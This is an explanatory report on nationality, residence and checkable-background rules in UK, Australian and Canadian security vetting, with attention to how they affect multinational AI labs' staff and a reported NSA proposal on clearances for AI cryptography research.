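# Nationality and residence rules in UK, Australian and Canadian security vetting, and what they mean for multinational AI labs

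## What security vetting is and when it reaches an AI lab

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may have access to classified information up to a stated level. Vetting is the process of checks and interviews on which that decision is based. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada each run their own system, although all three belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States and New Zealand. Each system considers a candidate's citizenship, how long the candidate has lived in places where officials can search the records, or both. These requirements cause little trouble for a workforce that grew up locally, but considerably more for frontier AI labs (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), because they hire across borders and many of their staff have recently moved country.

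### How a clearance comes about

Governments decide what level of vetting a post needs before they vet a person for it. In Britain the department responsible for the post decides, according to *National security vetting*, the government's guide to the levels. In Canada a manager and the department's chief security officer decide together. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025), they weigh the post's duties and authority, and the injury that would result from a leak of the information.

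A sponsor must request vetting of a particular person for a particular post. The sponsor is a government body or a company authorised by one. Britain's main vetting agency is United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office. According to its guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the sponsor is usually a human resources officer or a company security controller, who confirms that the role needs a clearance and that the employer has completed the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a pre-employment check of identity, right to work, job history and unspent convictions. In Australia, the employer sends the request to the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA). A Canadian company must first pass a security screening itself, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Personnel security screening overview*. Its company security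 officer must then justify each request, normally by pointing to a contract, subcontract or lease that requires the access.

Individuals cannot apply for their own clearance in any of the three countries. A lab therefore cannot have its researchers vetted as a precaution, and a researcher cannot get a clearance before looking for classified work. Canada and Britain make limited exceptions. Canada grants provisional clearances to some firms that need to see protected or classified papers before they bid. Britain allows a Security Check (SC), its clearance for regular access to SECRET material, for someone who could not make reasonable progress in a career without one. Neither exception helps a company with no government work in prospect.

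In Britain, the clearance belongs to the sponsor rather than the candidate, and the sponsor must tell UKSV when the holder leaves or no longer needs it. In Canada, a screening also belongs to the organisation that requested it, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contact the Contract Security Program*. An engineer who moves to another lab does not automatically keep the clearance, and a Canadian employer that wants to transfer an existing one must file its own justification.

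Once the request is in, the candidate fills in a long questionnaire and the agency starts to check it, with more checks for higher clearance levels. For an SC, British vetters look at criminal records, credit history and the files of the Security Service (MI5), and they interview the candidate only in exceptional cases. For Developed Vetting (DV), the clearance for regular access to TOP SECRET material, they also review all of the candidate's finances, interview referees, and interview the candidate, usually for about three hours, about loyalty, family, money, drugs, travel and general political views. AGSVA may add a psychological assessment. For a Canadian Secret clearance, officials verify ten years of background and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) assesses the candidate's loyalty to Canada. For Enhanced Top Secret, the highest Canadian level, the candidate also takes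 a polygraph examination.

An official, not always from the agency that ran the checks, then decides whether to grant the clearance. In Britain, this may be someone at UKSV, at the department or police force that needs the person, or at a security unit that serves several departments. In Australia, a vetting officer makes a recommendation and a separate decision-maker inside AGSVA decides. Canadian departments make their own decisions and can grant a clearance with conditions. They refuse only a small fraction of applicants, according to the Government of Canada's *Security screening*. This offers a lab limited reassurance, because the figure covers people who already had a post and a sponsor and leaves out anyone whose employer saw the eligibility rules and never put them forward.

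Public Services and Procurement Canada describes a need-to-know principle, under which even someone with the right level of clearance may see a document only if their job requires it.

### Citizenship, birthplace, right to work and residence

Citizenship, place of birth, the right to work and length of residence are separate facts about a person, though discussions of vetting often conflate them. For example, an engineer at a London lab might have been born in India, become a British citizen, and then spent six years in California before returning last spring. A French colleague without British citizenship might have lived in London continuously for twelve years. Both have the right to work in Britain, but the British citizen has a six-year gap in British records and the French colleague does not.

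The right to work is the fact an employer is most likely to have on file, but the least informative about clearance. In Britain, it is one item in the BPSS, the check that comes before any vetting. A visa that lets someone take a job has no bearing on whether they can hold SC clearance.

Citizenship and residence are separate tests, and in Australia different bodies apply them. According to AGSVA's *Security Clearance Applicant Guide Book*, the sponsor confirms that the candidate is an Australian citizen before requesting a clearance, while AGSVA judges whether the candidate has a checkable background, meaning a history it can verify for the whole period its checks cover. In exceptional circumstances, the sponsor can waive either or both requirements. UKSV's *Vetting explained* (updated October 2025) says that Britain now reserves relatively few posts for its own nationals. Canada requires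 citizenship only at Top Secret and above, a rule that the Government of Canada's *Is your security clearance up to date?* (2026) repeats for defence staff.

Country of birth is not an eligibility test in this general guidance. AGSVA accepts a citizenship certificate from an Australian born overseas and a birth certificate from someone born in Australia. Birthplace can still matter indirectly, because UKSV asks about connections overseas, especially in countries with which Britain has difficult relations, and a person born in such a country is more likely to have parents or siblings there. Vetters assess the risk a person presents case by case.

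### Why vetters care about residence and citizenship

A residence requirement is the number of recent years a person is expected to have lived in the country so that vetting officers can check its records. British criminal records, credit files and MI5 files will show a lot about someone who has spent a decade in Leeds and almost nothing about someone who arrived from São Paulo two years ago. The vetting officer therefore has no good way of finding out whether the newcomer has led a blameless life.

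Missing information can block a vetting decision even when nothing adverse has been found. Canadian departments handle unverifiable, missing and adverse information through the same procedure, called resolution of doubt. The department summarises the problem for the candidate, who can then explain or supply more evidence. Finding suitable referees can be a similar difficulty. In Australia, AGSVA prefers referees who are Australian citizens or permanent residents, and failing that citizens of the other Five Eyes countries. It may accept people from elsewhere, but may then ask for additional coverage. For the middle and upper Australian clearance levels, the personal referees must together cover all of the past ten years, which is awkward for a researcher who took a degree in one country, a doctorate in another and a first job in a third.

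The argument for requiring citizenship is that citizens owe allegiance to the state wherever they live, and that the state keeps some legal power over them after vetting ends. A foreign national owes allegiance to another state, which may be able to pressure or compel its citizens in ways the vetting country cannot see. If something goes wrong, a foreign national can also go home, and many countries will not extradite their own citizens. On this view, a residence requirement only helps the government check a person's past.

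It is unclear how far the argument for requiring citizenship goes, because secrecy law can bind foreigners too, and a dual citizen has two allegiances and two countries to go to. In Canada, CSIS appraises loyalty to the country at the Secret level, where citizenship is not required, so the government evidently thinks a non-citizen can be loyal enough for Secret material. It treats citizenship as a further assurance for the highest levels, separate from loyalty.

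### What each clearance opens

The three countries use similar names for their classifications but quite different names for their clearances. Australia's four clearances, from lowest to highest, are Baseline, Negative Vetting Level 1 (NV1), Negative Vetting Level 2 (NV2) and Positive Vetting (PV). Codeword material, in the last row of the table below, is so sensitive that readers need separate approval to see it as well as the usual clearance.

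| Material | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Secret | BPSS, which is not a clearance: OFFICIAL | Baseline: up to PROTECTED | Reliability status, which is not a clearance: Protected A and B |
| Secret | SC, which also allows occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | NV1 | Secret clearance, which also covers Confidential |
| Top Secret | DV | NV2 | Top Secret clearance |
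| Top Secret codeword | DV | PV | Separate admission on top of the clearance |

The rows match clearances only by the material they give access to. SC and NV1 both give access to Secret material, but the checks and the eligibility rules differ. The British system also has levels that do not fit the table, such as the Counter Terrorist Check, which is for people who work close to public figures at risk or have unescorted access to certain sensitive sites.

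### Nationality caveats

A nationality caveat is a marking that restricts a document to citizens of named countries, so other people cannot read it even if they hold the right level of clearance. Examples are UK EYES ONLY, AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) and Canadian Eyes Only.

A sponsor can waive the citizenship requirement so that AGSVA can clear a foreign national, but that person still cannot read material marked AUSTEO, which AGSVA (2024) describes as strictly for Australian citizens. Only the agency that wrote the document can make the information available to them. According to AGSVA (2025), that agency can reconsider the marking case by case if there is a business need, remove the sensitive parts, or apply a looser caveat, such as one that releases the information to named countries. The Department of Home Affairs updated the controls on information and personnel in its 2026 release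 of the protective security framework, which contains these rules, so a sponsor should check the current text before relying on the details.

A lab with a mixed team can easily underestimate this effect. It might win a Canadian contract at Secret level, obtain clearances for three citizens and two permanent residents, and then find that the two permanent residents may not see a particular annex. The contract negotiator would do well to ask about caveats before naming the team.

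### When a lab employee needs a clearance today

At present, an employee of an AI lab needs a clearance only when the work involves access to a government's classified information, systems or sites. Examples include an engineer who installs a model on a classified network and a researcher who reads classified threat reports to design a test. The much larger number of people who train, study and sell the company's models do not need one.

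Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. They are not classified simply because they are model weights. A lab produces them for itself, and none of the clearance levels above is defined by access to them. The most recent evidence is indirect but also suggests that weights are not classified. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described the labs on 6 December as companies that secure and police themselves. If a government trained a copy of a model on its own secret files, that copy would presumably be classified.

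In the UK, *National security vetting* extends SC and DV beyond people who handle classified papers to people who could, directly or indirectly, cause the same degree of damage. DV also covers frequent and uncontrolled access to the most sensitive category of nuclear material, which is a physical material rather than secret information. Under that wording, the government might not have to classify a lab's weights before vetting the staff who guard them. It would still need a department with authority over those posts, and it is hard to see which department would have that authority at a private company doing private research.

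### The NSA proposal on AI cryptography

The United States may soon take a more direct approach. On 6 December 2026 Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also describes two companion measures. The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking finding made with AI, and labs would limit how far their commercial users could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

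VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google alarmed the government by telling officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied, but sources told Reuters that all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

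Almost everything about the legal form of the NSA's proposed rules is unsettled, and it would be a mistake to plan a workforce around the details. The NSA has shared the rules with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, who would impose or enforce them, or how widely they would apply. Reuters based its account on two anonymous sources, and the NSA did not answer its questions. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the account the next day without independently confirming it.

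The idea is still worth taking seriously because it reverses the usual order. Ordinarily, a company's staff need clearances because a contract gives them access to a government secret. Here the company would make the discovery itself, with its own model, and the clearance requirement would apply to the research. Some mathematicians at a lab that had never sought a government contract could need official permission to continue their existing work. Governments often require clearances for private employees doing sensitive public work but, as Reuters pointed out, have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters called the proposal potentially the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of encryption programs.

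Classifying research would affect foreign staff first. One of the sources said some non-American cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict the research to American staff.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the government's claim to decide in this area, arguing that code-breaking is a special case because the state has an unusually strong interest in it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. Both could be right, since a government may have good reason to control a result but be unable to stop someone in another country from finding it a few months later. One of the sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, and mentioned estimates that Chinese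 models are only 90 days behind.

Such a rule would also be hard to confine to cryptography. A model that has found a weakness once can probably find it again for anyone who asks the right question. Clearing the handful of people who read the finding would therefore protect rather little unless the lab also restricted who could run the model without safeguards. The group with that access is likely to be much larger and to include people who have never worked on cryptography. The proposed limits on commercial users suggest that the NSA has seen part of this problem. It is not clear from reporting so far whether the clearance rule would extend to the engineers who maintain the model.

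It is also unclear what would happen to a lab's staff in London, Sydney or Toronto. The proposal is for clearances issued by the US government, so a British mathematician with a current DV would have a clearance from the wrong country. Allies sometimes recognise each other's clearances, and AGSVA can accept some from other Five Eyes governments. The reports leave open whether the US government would do the same for research inside a private company.

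## Checking a candidate against the UK rules

Staff at a lab's London office would go through the British system for any work on UK classified material. Assessors weigh the favourable and unfavourable information about a person against the security needs of the post, with no set criteria for passing or failing, according to *Government security vetting*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, an independent think tank. But the checks come in a fixed order, so an employer can usually predict which check will be difficult for someone who has lived abroad.

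The UK rules can produce different results for the two engineers in the earlier example, the British citizen just back from six years in California and her French colleague, who has lived in London for twelve.

### The Baseline Personnel Security Standard

The employer carries out the BPSS check itself or pays a supplier to do so. Under the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024), the check begins when the candidate accepts a provisional offer, and the employer cannot make a formal offer until the candidate passes. The employer must verify the candidate's identity, right to work and at least three years of employment or study, and must check for unspent criminal convictions. A conviction becomes spent after the offender has gone a period fixed by law without reoffending.

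The employer cannot start a vetting application until it has checked the candidate's identity and right to work. It can do the other two checks while the application is in progress, as long as it finishes them before clearance is granted. This helps a candidate whose police certificate from abroad is slow to arrive.

If a candidate has spent six months or more of the last three years abroad, the employer must ask for further evidence, such as proof of the foreign address, a reference from an employer or university there, or a police certificate from the country concerned. This applies to the engineer back from California but not to her French colleague. HM Revenue and Customs payroll records can prove a British job but won't cover her American one. The British bodies that issue criminal record certificates have no access to foreign records, so if their certificate leaves too many questions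 unanswered, the employer must get a police check from the United States.

Someone who has just arrived may lack the bills and bank statements that prove a British address. The employer can then judge the case on whatever evidence there is. It may ask for a signed photograph and a statement from someone in a recognised profession who has known the candidate for at least two years.

At this stage, an employer can still hire a candidate who has lived in the UK only briefly. The standard gives limited UK residence as an example of a problem that employers can manage as a risk. But the candidate must have the right to work. A BPSS pass doesn't expire, but if a candidate has only limited permission to stay in the UK, the employer must check that permission again before it runs out.

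### Which vetting checks fail after years abroad

The table below covers the BPSS and the vetting checks that follow it. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) is included because SC and DV build on the CTC. The last column lists partial substitutes, which a decision-maker does not have to accept.

| Check | Where it applies | Effect of recent years abroad | What may fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment history | BPSS | No British payroll record | References from foreign employers or universities |
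| Criminal record | BPSS (unspent convictions); CTC, SC and DV (spent ones too) | Foreign convictions do not appear | Police certificate from the country concerned |
| Employer's own files | CTC, SC, DV | Little on file for any new recruit | Time in the job |
| MI5 records | CTC, SC, DV | MI5 is less likely to hold anything | Foreign security records, if vetters can get them |
| Credit history | SC, DV | British credit file is short or empty | Financial questionnaire |
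| Full review of finances | DV | Accounts and debts may be overseas | The candidate's own documents |
| Referees | DV | People who know the candidate best live abroad | Telephone interviews |
| Interview with the candidate | DV; exceptionally CTC and SC | Little direct effect | Not needed |

The checks of MI5 and credit records are the hardest to interpret, because an empty result can look the same as a good one. For example, a British credit agency would have no record of a defaulted loan in San Francisco, so the decision-maker has to judge how much to rely on a clean result.

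According to the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), an SC can include checks of the criminal and security records of relevant foreign countries where vetters think them necessary. Such checks seem more practical with the United States or France than with China or Russia. A request to either of the latter would reveal the name of someone about to handle British secrets, and vetters would have little reason to trust the answer.

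Checks of police and MI5 records can extend to a candidate's partner, recent former partners, parents, partner's parents and housemates, so the candidate's own long residence in the UK does not solve every problem. The French engineer's parents in Lyon, for example, probably have no British records, even though he may have twelve years of them.

For DV, candidates need referees who know them well and who, between them, have known them for a significant part of their lives. Many candidates have trouble with this even without a history overseas. UK Security Vetting's *Security Clearance Applicant eBook v2* reports that 56% of cases include unsuitable referees or incorrect contact details, and that 80% of applications have missing or incorrect data. Someone who has lived in three countries has more addresses, employers and telephone numbers to list, and so more chances to make a mistake. A referee's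 distance is probably less of an obstacle than it once was, since the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*, a page for its own recruits, describes referee interviews by telephone as well as in person.

A lab could also encounter the Enhanced Security Check, a level between SC and DV, without expecting it. According to *National security vetting*, it covers certain agreed roles, including posts with access to SECRET codeword material and posts with a high level of access to specified information systems. An engineer who administers a model on a classified network might well fall into the second group. The check adds a detailed interview, a full review of finances and a questionnaire about internet use. The interview could help a candidate with few British records by giving the vetters information to assess, but an employer cannot choose this level for that reason.

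### How many years of residence a candidate needs

Under the central policy, candidates need to have lived in the UK long enough for the checks to be meaningful. The Cabinet Office puts this at 3 to 10 years, depending on the level of clearance. A lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar", but decision-makers must consider which checks are possible and what information they would produce.

Departments and employers commonly ask for three years' residence for CTC, five for SC and ten for DV. These figures fall within the Cabinet Office's range of three to ten years, but the 2018 policy does not assign a number of years to any particular level.

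Under the policy, a decision-maker could grant SC to someone who has lived in Britain for four years and has good evidence from elsewhere. But if the employer requires five years to apply, the decision-maker never sees the case. The employer may have good reason, since turning away candidates it knows its department will refuse saves everyone several months. But many employers probably copy the figure from one job advert to the next without asking the department whether it would make an exception.

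The policy also leaves open how to count the years. Suppose the engineer back from California had lived in Britain for fifteen years before she left. A sponsor that counts only unbroken recent residence would credit her with a few months, short of even the three-year figure. A sponsor that asks whether British records allow a fair judgement of her would have plenty of earlier records to use, but none for the six years that matter most. Her French colleague meets the ten-year figure for DV however the years are counted. An employer should ask the sponsor how it counts time abroad, and whether its figure is a threshold or a guide, before dropping a candidate.

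The 2018 policy is no longer the latest edition. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which inspects security at civil nuclear sites, cites a fifth version dated January 2022 in *Cooperation of Departments with responsibility for delivering vetting and ongoing personnel security* (2025). The residence paragraph did not change between the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017) and the 2018 edition. The approach seems to have continued since then, because the 2024 rules for the BPSS also treat a lack of residence as a possible obstacle whose importance depends on the role. An employer should still check the range of 3 to 10 years against the 2022 edition before relying on it.

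The public document is also only part of the policy. ONR lists a Personnel Security Policy and a Personnel Security Standard, both marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a label for government information that needs extra care. It treats these two documents, along with a strategy that requires a government account to open, as the current statement of what the Cabinet Office expects. A lab with no government contract has probably not seen them. If a sponsor quotes a rule that the lab cannot find in the published guidance, the rule may come from one of these documents or only from the sponsor's usual practice, and the lab would have to ask which.

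### Whether a candidate has to be British

The government's published guide to the clearance levels lists no general citizenship condition for SC or DV. This is consistent with UKSV's remark that relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals. The French engineer could in principle hold either clearance, and he is the stronger of the two candidates on residence.

Nationality restrictions depend on the post. The best known are the Civil Service Nationality Rules, which determine who may work as a civil servant and reserve some posts for UK nationals. According to the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard*, they apply only to civil servants, so they don't cover an engineer employed by a lab on a government contract. They would apply if the same engineer joined the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department.

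The intelligence agencies are stricter. MI5, MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) recruit only British citizens, though they have generally been willing to consider those who hold a second nationality. Each agency sets its own terms and revises them from time to time, so a candidate should go by the current job advert.

Some defence posts also require British citizenship, and small differences in wording can change who qualifies. Someone with British and Canadian passports can apply for a post open to British citizens, but might have to give up Canadian citizenship to take one open only to people with no other nationality. Employers tend to record one nationality for each member of staff, often from the passport the person showed on the first day, so their records will not show a second nationality.

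All these are conditions for working directly for an agency or ministry. A contractor's staff may not face the same ones, but the body that awards the contract may impose its own, and the French engineer could not see a document marked for UK eyes only, whatever his clearance. British vetting also covers people who need classified material from another country, and that country may restrict which nationalities can see it. A lab should ask about each of these restrictions before deciding that a foreign national is suitable for a cleared team.

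### How vetters weigh ties to other countries

A candidate who meets the residence figure and faces no citizenship condition can still have difficulty because of connections abroad. UKSV asks about those connections. It also asks which family members and friends might have significant influence over the candidate, and whether that influence could be improper. At DV level, the interview may also cover citizenship and friendships, according to *DV*, the agency's guidance pack for applicants.

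Under the Cabinet Office policy, vetters consider whether a circumstance makes a person vulnerable to pressure or improper influence, or might lead them to breach security. The government does not publish a list of countries with a weight for each. If two researchers had identical careers, but one had elderly parents in Lyon and the other had elderly parents in Shenzhen, vetters would worry more about the second, because the Chinese state has the means and a motive to put pressure on the parents. The judgement would presumably also depend on how often the researcher visits, whether he sends money home and whether a relative works for the state.

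The 2018 policy lists the grounds on which a department may refuse or withdraw a clearance: dishonesty, susceptibility to pressure, other signs of unreliability, and links to people or activities associated with threats such as espionage and terrorism. Neither foreign nationality nor a short period of residence is on the list. When a department turns down a recent arrival with nothing against her, it is presumably because the checks could not provide the assurance that the clearance level requires. ONR quotes most of the same grounds from the 2022 edition, so they appear to have survived the revision.

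Much then depends on individual officials' judgement. The Cabinet Office tells assessors not to let personal or cultural bias affect them. However, the Institute for Government cites a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee which found that most vetting officers were still white, male and middle-aged, and that their own backgrounds had shaped their approach. UKSV has since published lists of checks and short films for applicants to try to make the process less mysterious. The government does not regularly collect data on the diversity of clearance holders, so it is hard to tell whether foreign-born candidates now do better.

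Candidates have more control over how honest they are than over any of this. Concealment counts as evidence of dishonesty, and a department can refuse someone for lying about something that would have caused no trouble if disclosed. For someone with relatives in a country that raises security concerns, leaving out a cousin or a short trip is a much larger risk than disclosing it. The duty to disclose continues after clearance. ONR expects nuclear employers to remind cleared staff to report changes such as a new relationship, a change of nationality, an arrest or serious money trouble.

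### Who decides, and what they can decide

Under the Cabinet Office policy, the department that requires the clearance makes the decision, although in some cases an official at UKSV or a shared security unit does.

A lab cannot take over this role, even if it sponsors its own staff. Some contractors can hold accreditation under Industry Personnel Security Assurance, but only if their workers have a continuing need for access to material at SECRET or above, or to sites that require vetting. Accreditation is at the accreditors' discretion, according to the *IPSA Policy May 2021* (2021). An accredited company sponsors its own staff and stays responsible for them until the clearance lapses or moves to another sponsor, but it does not decide who gets clearance.

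Because each department makes its own decision, two departments may treat the same person differently. A department that badly needs an engineer may accept a gap in her records that another would not, and a department that receives someone with an existing clearance can review it before accepting it. A lab would do well to speak to the department's security staff before putting forward a borderline candidate.

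Departments may have become more cautious about such cases in 2026. Sir Olly Robbins, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, lost his job in a scandal over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, whom the government had made ambassador to the United States. Officials who saw a colleague lose his job over a vetting case may be less willing to accept a risk. Robbins began a legal challenge in July, according to Civil Service World's *Olly Robbins launches legal challenge over Mandelson vetting sacking* (2026). The government has since agreed to open-source checks on people whom ministers propose to appoint directly, according to UK Parliament's *Mandelson report* (2026), though this has little to do with a contractor's engineer.

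The decision-maker has more options than yes or no. The *DV* guidance pack lists these outcomes:

- The department grants the clearance outright.
- It grants the clearance with aftercare, which usually means a review of one particular risk after 18 months to 2 years.
- It grants the clearance with caveats or restrictions, to reduce a risk or a conflict of interest.
- It refuses the clearance.
- It refuses the clearance and reviews whether the person should keep the one they already hold.

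Candidates can also withdraw at any point, though they may then be unable to do the job.

Outcomes between unconditional clearance and refusal are likely to matter most to an international workforce. A department might grant SC to the engineer back from California and review her finances in two years, when she will have a British credit history. It might clear someone with family in a country that raises security concerns but bar him from work relating to that country. The employer has to know about such a restriction to apply it, and ONR expects nuclear firms to have a way of passing the details to line managers.

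The last outcome on the list can affect an engineer who already holds SC and applies for DV. DV vetting involves a much closer look at her life, and if the department refuses DV, she could lose her SC as well. A lab that seeks DV as a precaution for someone whose work needs only SC exposes that person to unnecessary risk.

A clearance also has to be renewed. Cabinet Office policy requires a formal review after ten years for SC and seven for DV. The SC period drops to seven years if the holder works for a contractor without Facility Security Clearance, the government's approval for a company to hold classified material on its premises. Whoever owns the risk can order an earlier review or set shorter periods for a whole category of workers, such as subcontractors.

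### Routes of appeal

Existing employees can appeal against a refusal or withdrawal of security clearance, but job applicants mostly cannot. Under the 2018 policy, an employee first uses the department's internal appeal. The person who hears it must have had no part in the original decision and must have access to everything the first decision-maker saw. If the decision relied on advice from the police or the intelligence agencies, that person can also ask for the material behind the advice.

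An employee who loses has 28 days to register an appeal with the Security Vetting Appeals Panel. A senior judge chairs the three-member panel, which holds a hearing. If the case depends on secrets that the employee may not see, the panel can, in exceptional circumstances, let the employee request a special advocate. The panel can recommend that the department grant or restore the clearance, but the head of the department makes the final decision. The panel cannot award compensation.

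People who work for government contractors can also use the panel once they have exhausted the internal appeal, but job applicants cannot. The Institute for Government doesn't separate employees from applicants when it describes the right to appeal, so the 2022 edition is worth checking. If the restriction still stands, a lab has a reason to hire a foreign or recently returned engineer for unclassified work first and seek the clearance later, because she could then appeal as an existing employee.

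She would also be more likely to learn why she was refused, because departments give existing employees reasons where they can. They have no general duty to give reasons to a rejected applicant, who may never find out whether the problem was a gap in the records, a relative or something in an interview. Someone the employer screened out for lack of residence is in an even weaker position, because there is no vetting decision to challenge.

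Applicants and employees can also bring a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal. British equality law counts nationality as part of race, but the government may have a defence because the law allows proportionate measures to safeguard national security. Applicants, staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which has the right to examine intelligence material. Anyone who has exhausted the other remedies can ask the High Court for judicial review. The court can quash an unreasonable or badly made decision and send it back to the department, but it cannot grant the clearance itself.

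## Checking a candidate against the Australian rules

Suppose the two engineers from the London example worked in Sydney instead. The one just back from six years in California is an Australian citizen, and her French colleague has lived in Sydney for twelve years as a permanent resident. His long residence made him the stronger candidate for SC in Britain, but in Australia he cannot hold any clearance unless a government body makes a formal exception for him. She would now be the stronger candidate, since she mainly has to show what she was doing in California.

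### The two eligibility tests

The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) is the Australian government's rulebook for protecting its people, information and resources. According to AGSVA, the PSPF's requirements for citizenship and a checkable background apply at every clearance level. A Baseline candidate therefore faces the same two tests as a PV candidate, though AGSVA checks fewer years of the Baseline candidate's background.

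After the sponsor has settled the citizenship test, AGSVA's staff also check the candidate's papers for evidence of citizenship before going further, under an internal instruction called the *Clearance Coordination Process*.

An employer who relies on place of birth can easily misjudge a candidate's citizenship. AGSVA accepts a birth certificate as sufficient proof of citizenship only from people born in Australia before 20 August 1986. Anyone born there on or after that date needs further proof, such as an Australian passport or evidence of a parent's citizenship. For example, an engineer born in Melbourne in 1995 to parents on student visas and raised in Singapore is probably not an Australian citizen.

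A candidate with a second nationality can still pass the test, but AGSVA may consider that nationality later, when it judges whether the person is suitable. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the vetting system in 2017 and reported that the guidelines then in force listed foreign citizenship and contact with foreign nationals as possible concerns, but accepted that a person might have harmless reasons for holding several citizenships.

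The sponsor knows from the start whether a candidate is a citizen, but AGSVA assesses the candidate's background, so problems there may not emerge until vetting is well under way. A lab can reduce this risk by asking the candidate for a month-by-month account of the relevant years before the sponsor files a request.

### What makes a background checkable

AGSVA checks a longer period for higher clearances. The table also gives the minimum number of referees and how often AGSVA reviews each clearance.

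| Clearance | History the candidate must supply | Referees | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 years | 1 | Every 15 years |
| NV1 | 10 years | 2 | Every 10 years |
| NV2 | 10 years | 2 | Every 7 years |
| PV | Since age 16, or 10 years for applicants under 26 | 5 | Every 7 years |

These periods apply to jobs, addresses and education. Baseline candidates must list ten years of overseas trips, even though the rest of their history covers only five. PV covers a much longer period for anyone in mid-career. A 40-year-old, for example, must account for 24 years. A PV candidate may also have to prove every address in that period, whereas AGSVA asks candidates at the lower levels to prove only one previous address.

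The government's compliance report for 2016–17, as quoted by Barnold Law (2018), treated a background as uncheckable if more than 12 months of it could not be verified. The months are cumulative, so several short gaps can make a background uncheckable. For example, someone might have spent four months travelling after university, five months subletting a room in Berlin without a lease, and four months at a start-up that has since closed and whose founders no longer answer email. None of these gaps is unusual for an AI researcher in their late twenties, but they total 13 months, which is over the limit.

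The published tests set no minimum period of residence in Australia, unlike the British practice of asking for three, five or ten years. Time abroad matters only if AGSVA cannot verify it. The engineer back from California probably has payslips, tax returns and American former colleagues who can act as referees, so her six years there could well pass. She would find it much harder to pass if she had spent two of those years freelancing from a series of rented rooms in South-East Asia.

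### Why a permanent resident is ineligible even for Baseline

Permanent residence allows a person to live and work in Australia indefinitely, but eligibility for a clearance depends only on citizenship, so the French engineer's twelve years in Sydney do not help him. He is ineligible by default at every level, although his background may be easier to check than that of most citizens in his office.

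Baseline is the lowest clearance, but some departments require it of everyone. ANAO found that the Attorney-General's Department, the Department of Home Affairs and the Digital Transformation Agency all did so in 2017, because a Baseline clearance was a condition of access to their networks. An engineer installing a lab's model on such a network would presumably need the same clearance. In Britain, someone doing similar work on an OFFICIAL system might need only the BPSS, which is open to foreign nationals. A lab with a team of mixed nationality might therefore be able to have everyone start work in London but only its Australian citizens in Canberra.

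The obvious remedy is for the employee to become a citizen. The Australian Citizenship Act 2007 generally requires four years of lawful residence immediately before the application, the last 12 months as a permanent resident. The applicant may spend no more than 12 months of the four years abroad, including no more than 90 days in the final year. Processing the application and arranging the ceremony take further months, so a researcher who has just arrived on a work visa should expect to wait about five years. Since July 2023, New Zealanders have been able to apply after four years without first becoming permanent residents.

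The travel limits could affect staff at a multinational lab. A researcher who makes two long visits a year to headquarters in San Francisco might unintentionally exceed 90 days abroad and have to delay the application. A special residence route exists for people in certain jobs that require regular international travel. According to Migration Alliance (2026), the government widened it in March 2026, and the changes included a new category for ministers of religion in senior leadership positions. But the route remains open only in specific and exceptional circumstances, and an employer should check that AI research is on the list of occupations before relying on the route.

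Some employees will not want to apply. China and India do not let citizens keep their nationality after acquiring another, so a researcher from either country would have to give up their original nationality to become eligible for a clearance.

Becoming a citizen also satisfies only one of the two tests. A researcher aged 35 might have moved to Sydney in January 2022, applied for citizenship in January 2026 and become a citizen in early 2027. By then she would have lived in Australia for five years, enough to cover the whole Baseline period. For NV1 or NV2, half of the ten years under review would fall before she arrived. If AGSVA can verify those years, she could qualify at once. If it can verify none of them, and the 12-month allowance still applies, she would have to wait until January 2031, when only one year of the ten would predate her move. Waiting would not help her with PV, because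 the period always goes back to her sixteenth birthday. AGSVA would have to verify her earlier life abroad, or her sponsor would have to waive the requirement.

### How a sponsor obtains an eligibility waiver

An eligibility waiver is a sponsor's formal decision to set aside the citizenship or checkable-background requirement for one person in one role. The decision rests with the accountable authority, which the Department of Home Affairs' *Glossary* defines as the person or people in control of a Commonwealth entity's operations. In a government department, this is the secretary. The accountable authority can delegate the decision to the entity's chief security officer, a senior official who must hold at least an NV1 clearance.

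A lab cannot waive the rules for its own staff, even if it has permission to sponsor clearances. It has to persuade the government body it is working for to waive them, and that body then carries the risk.

The process for a citizenship waiver starts with an exceptional business case. AGSVA lists circumstances that might justify one:

- The foreign national is necessary to meet a critical objective.
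- The sponsor cannot redesign the role to restrict its access to classified material.
- No Australian citizen can perform the role.
- The person's country of allegiance creates no conflict of interest with the role.
- The person is a permanent resident who is actively seeking citizenship and will obtain it within a reasonable period.

AGSVA introduces the list with "such as", so it is unclear whether a candidate must meet all five conditions. A careful sponsor would try to address each of them anyway.

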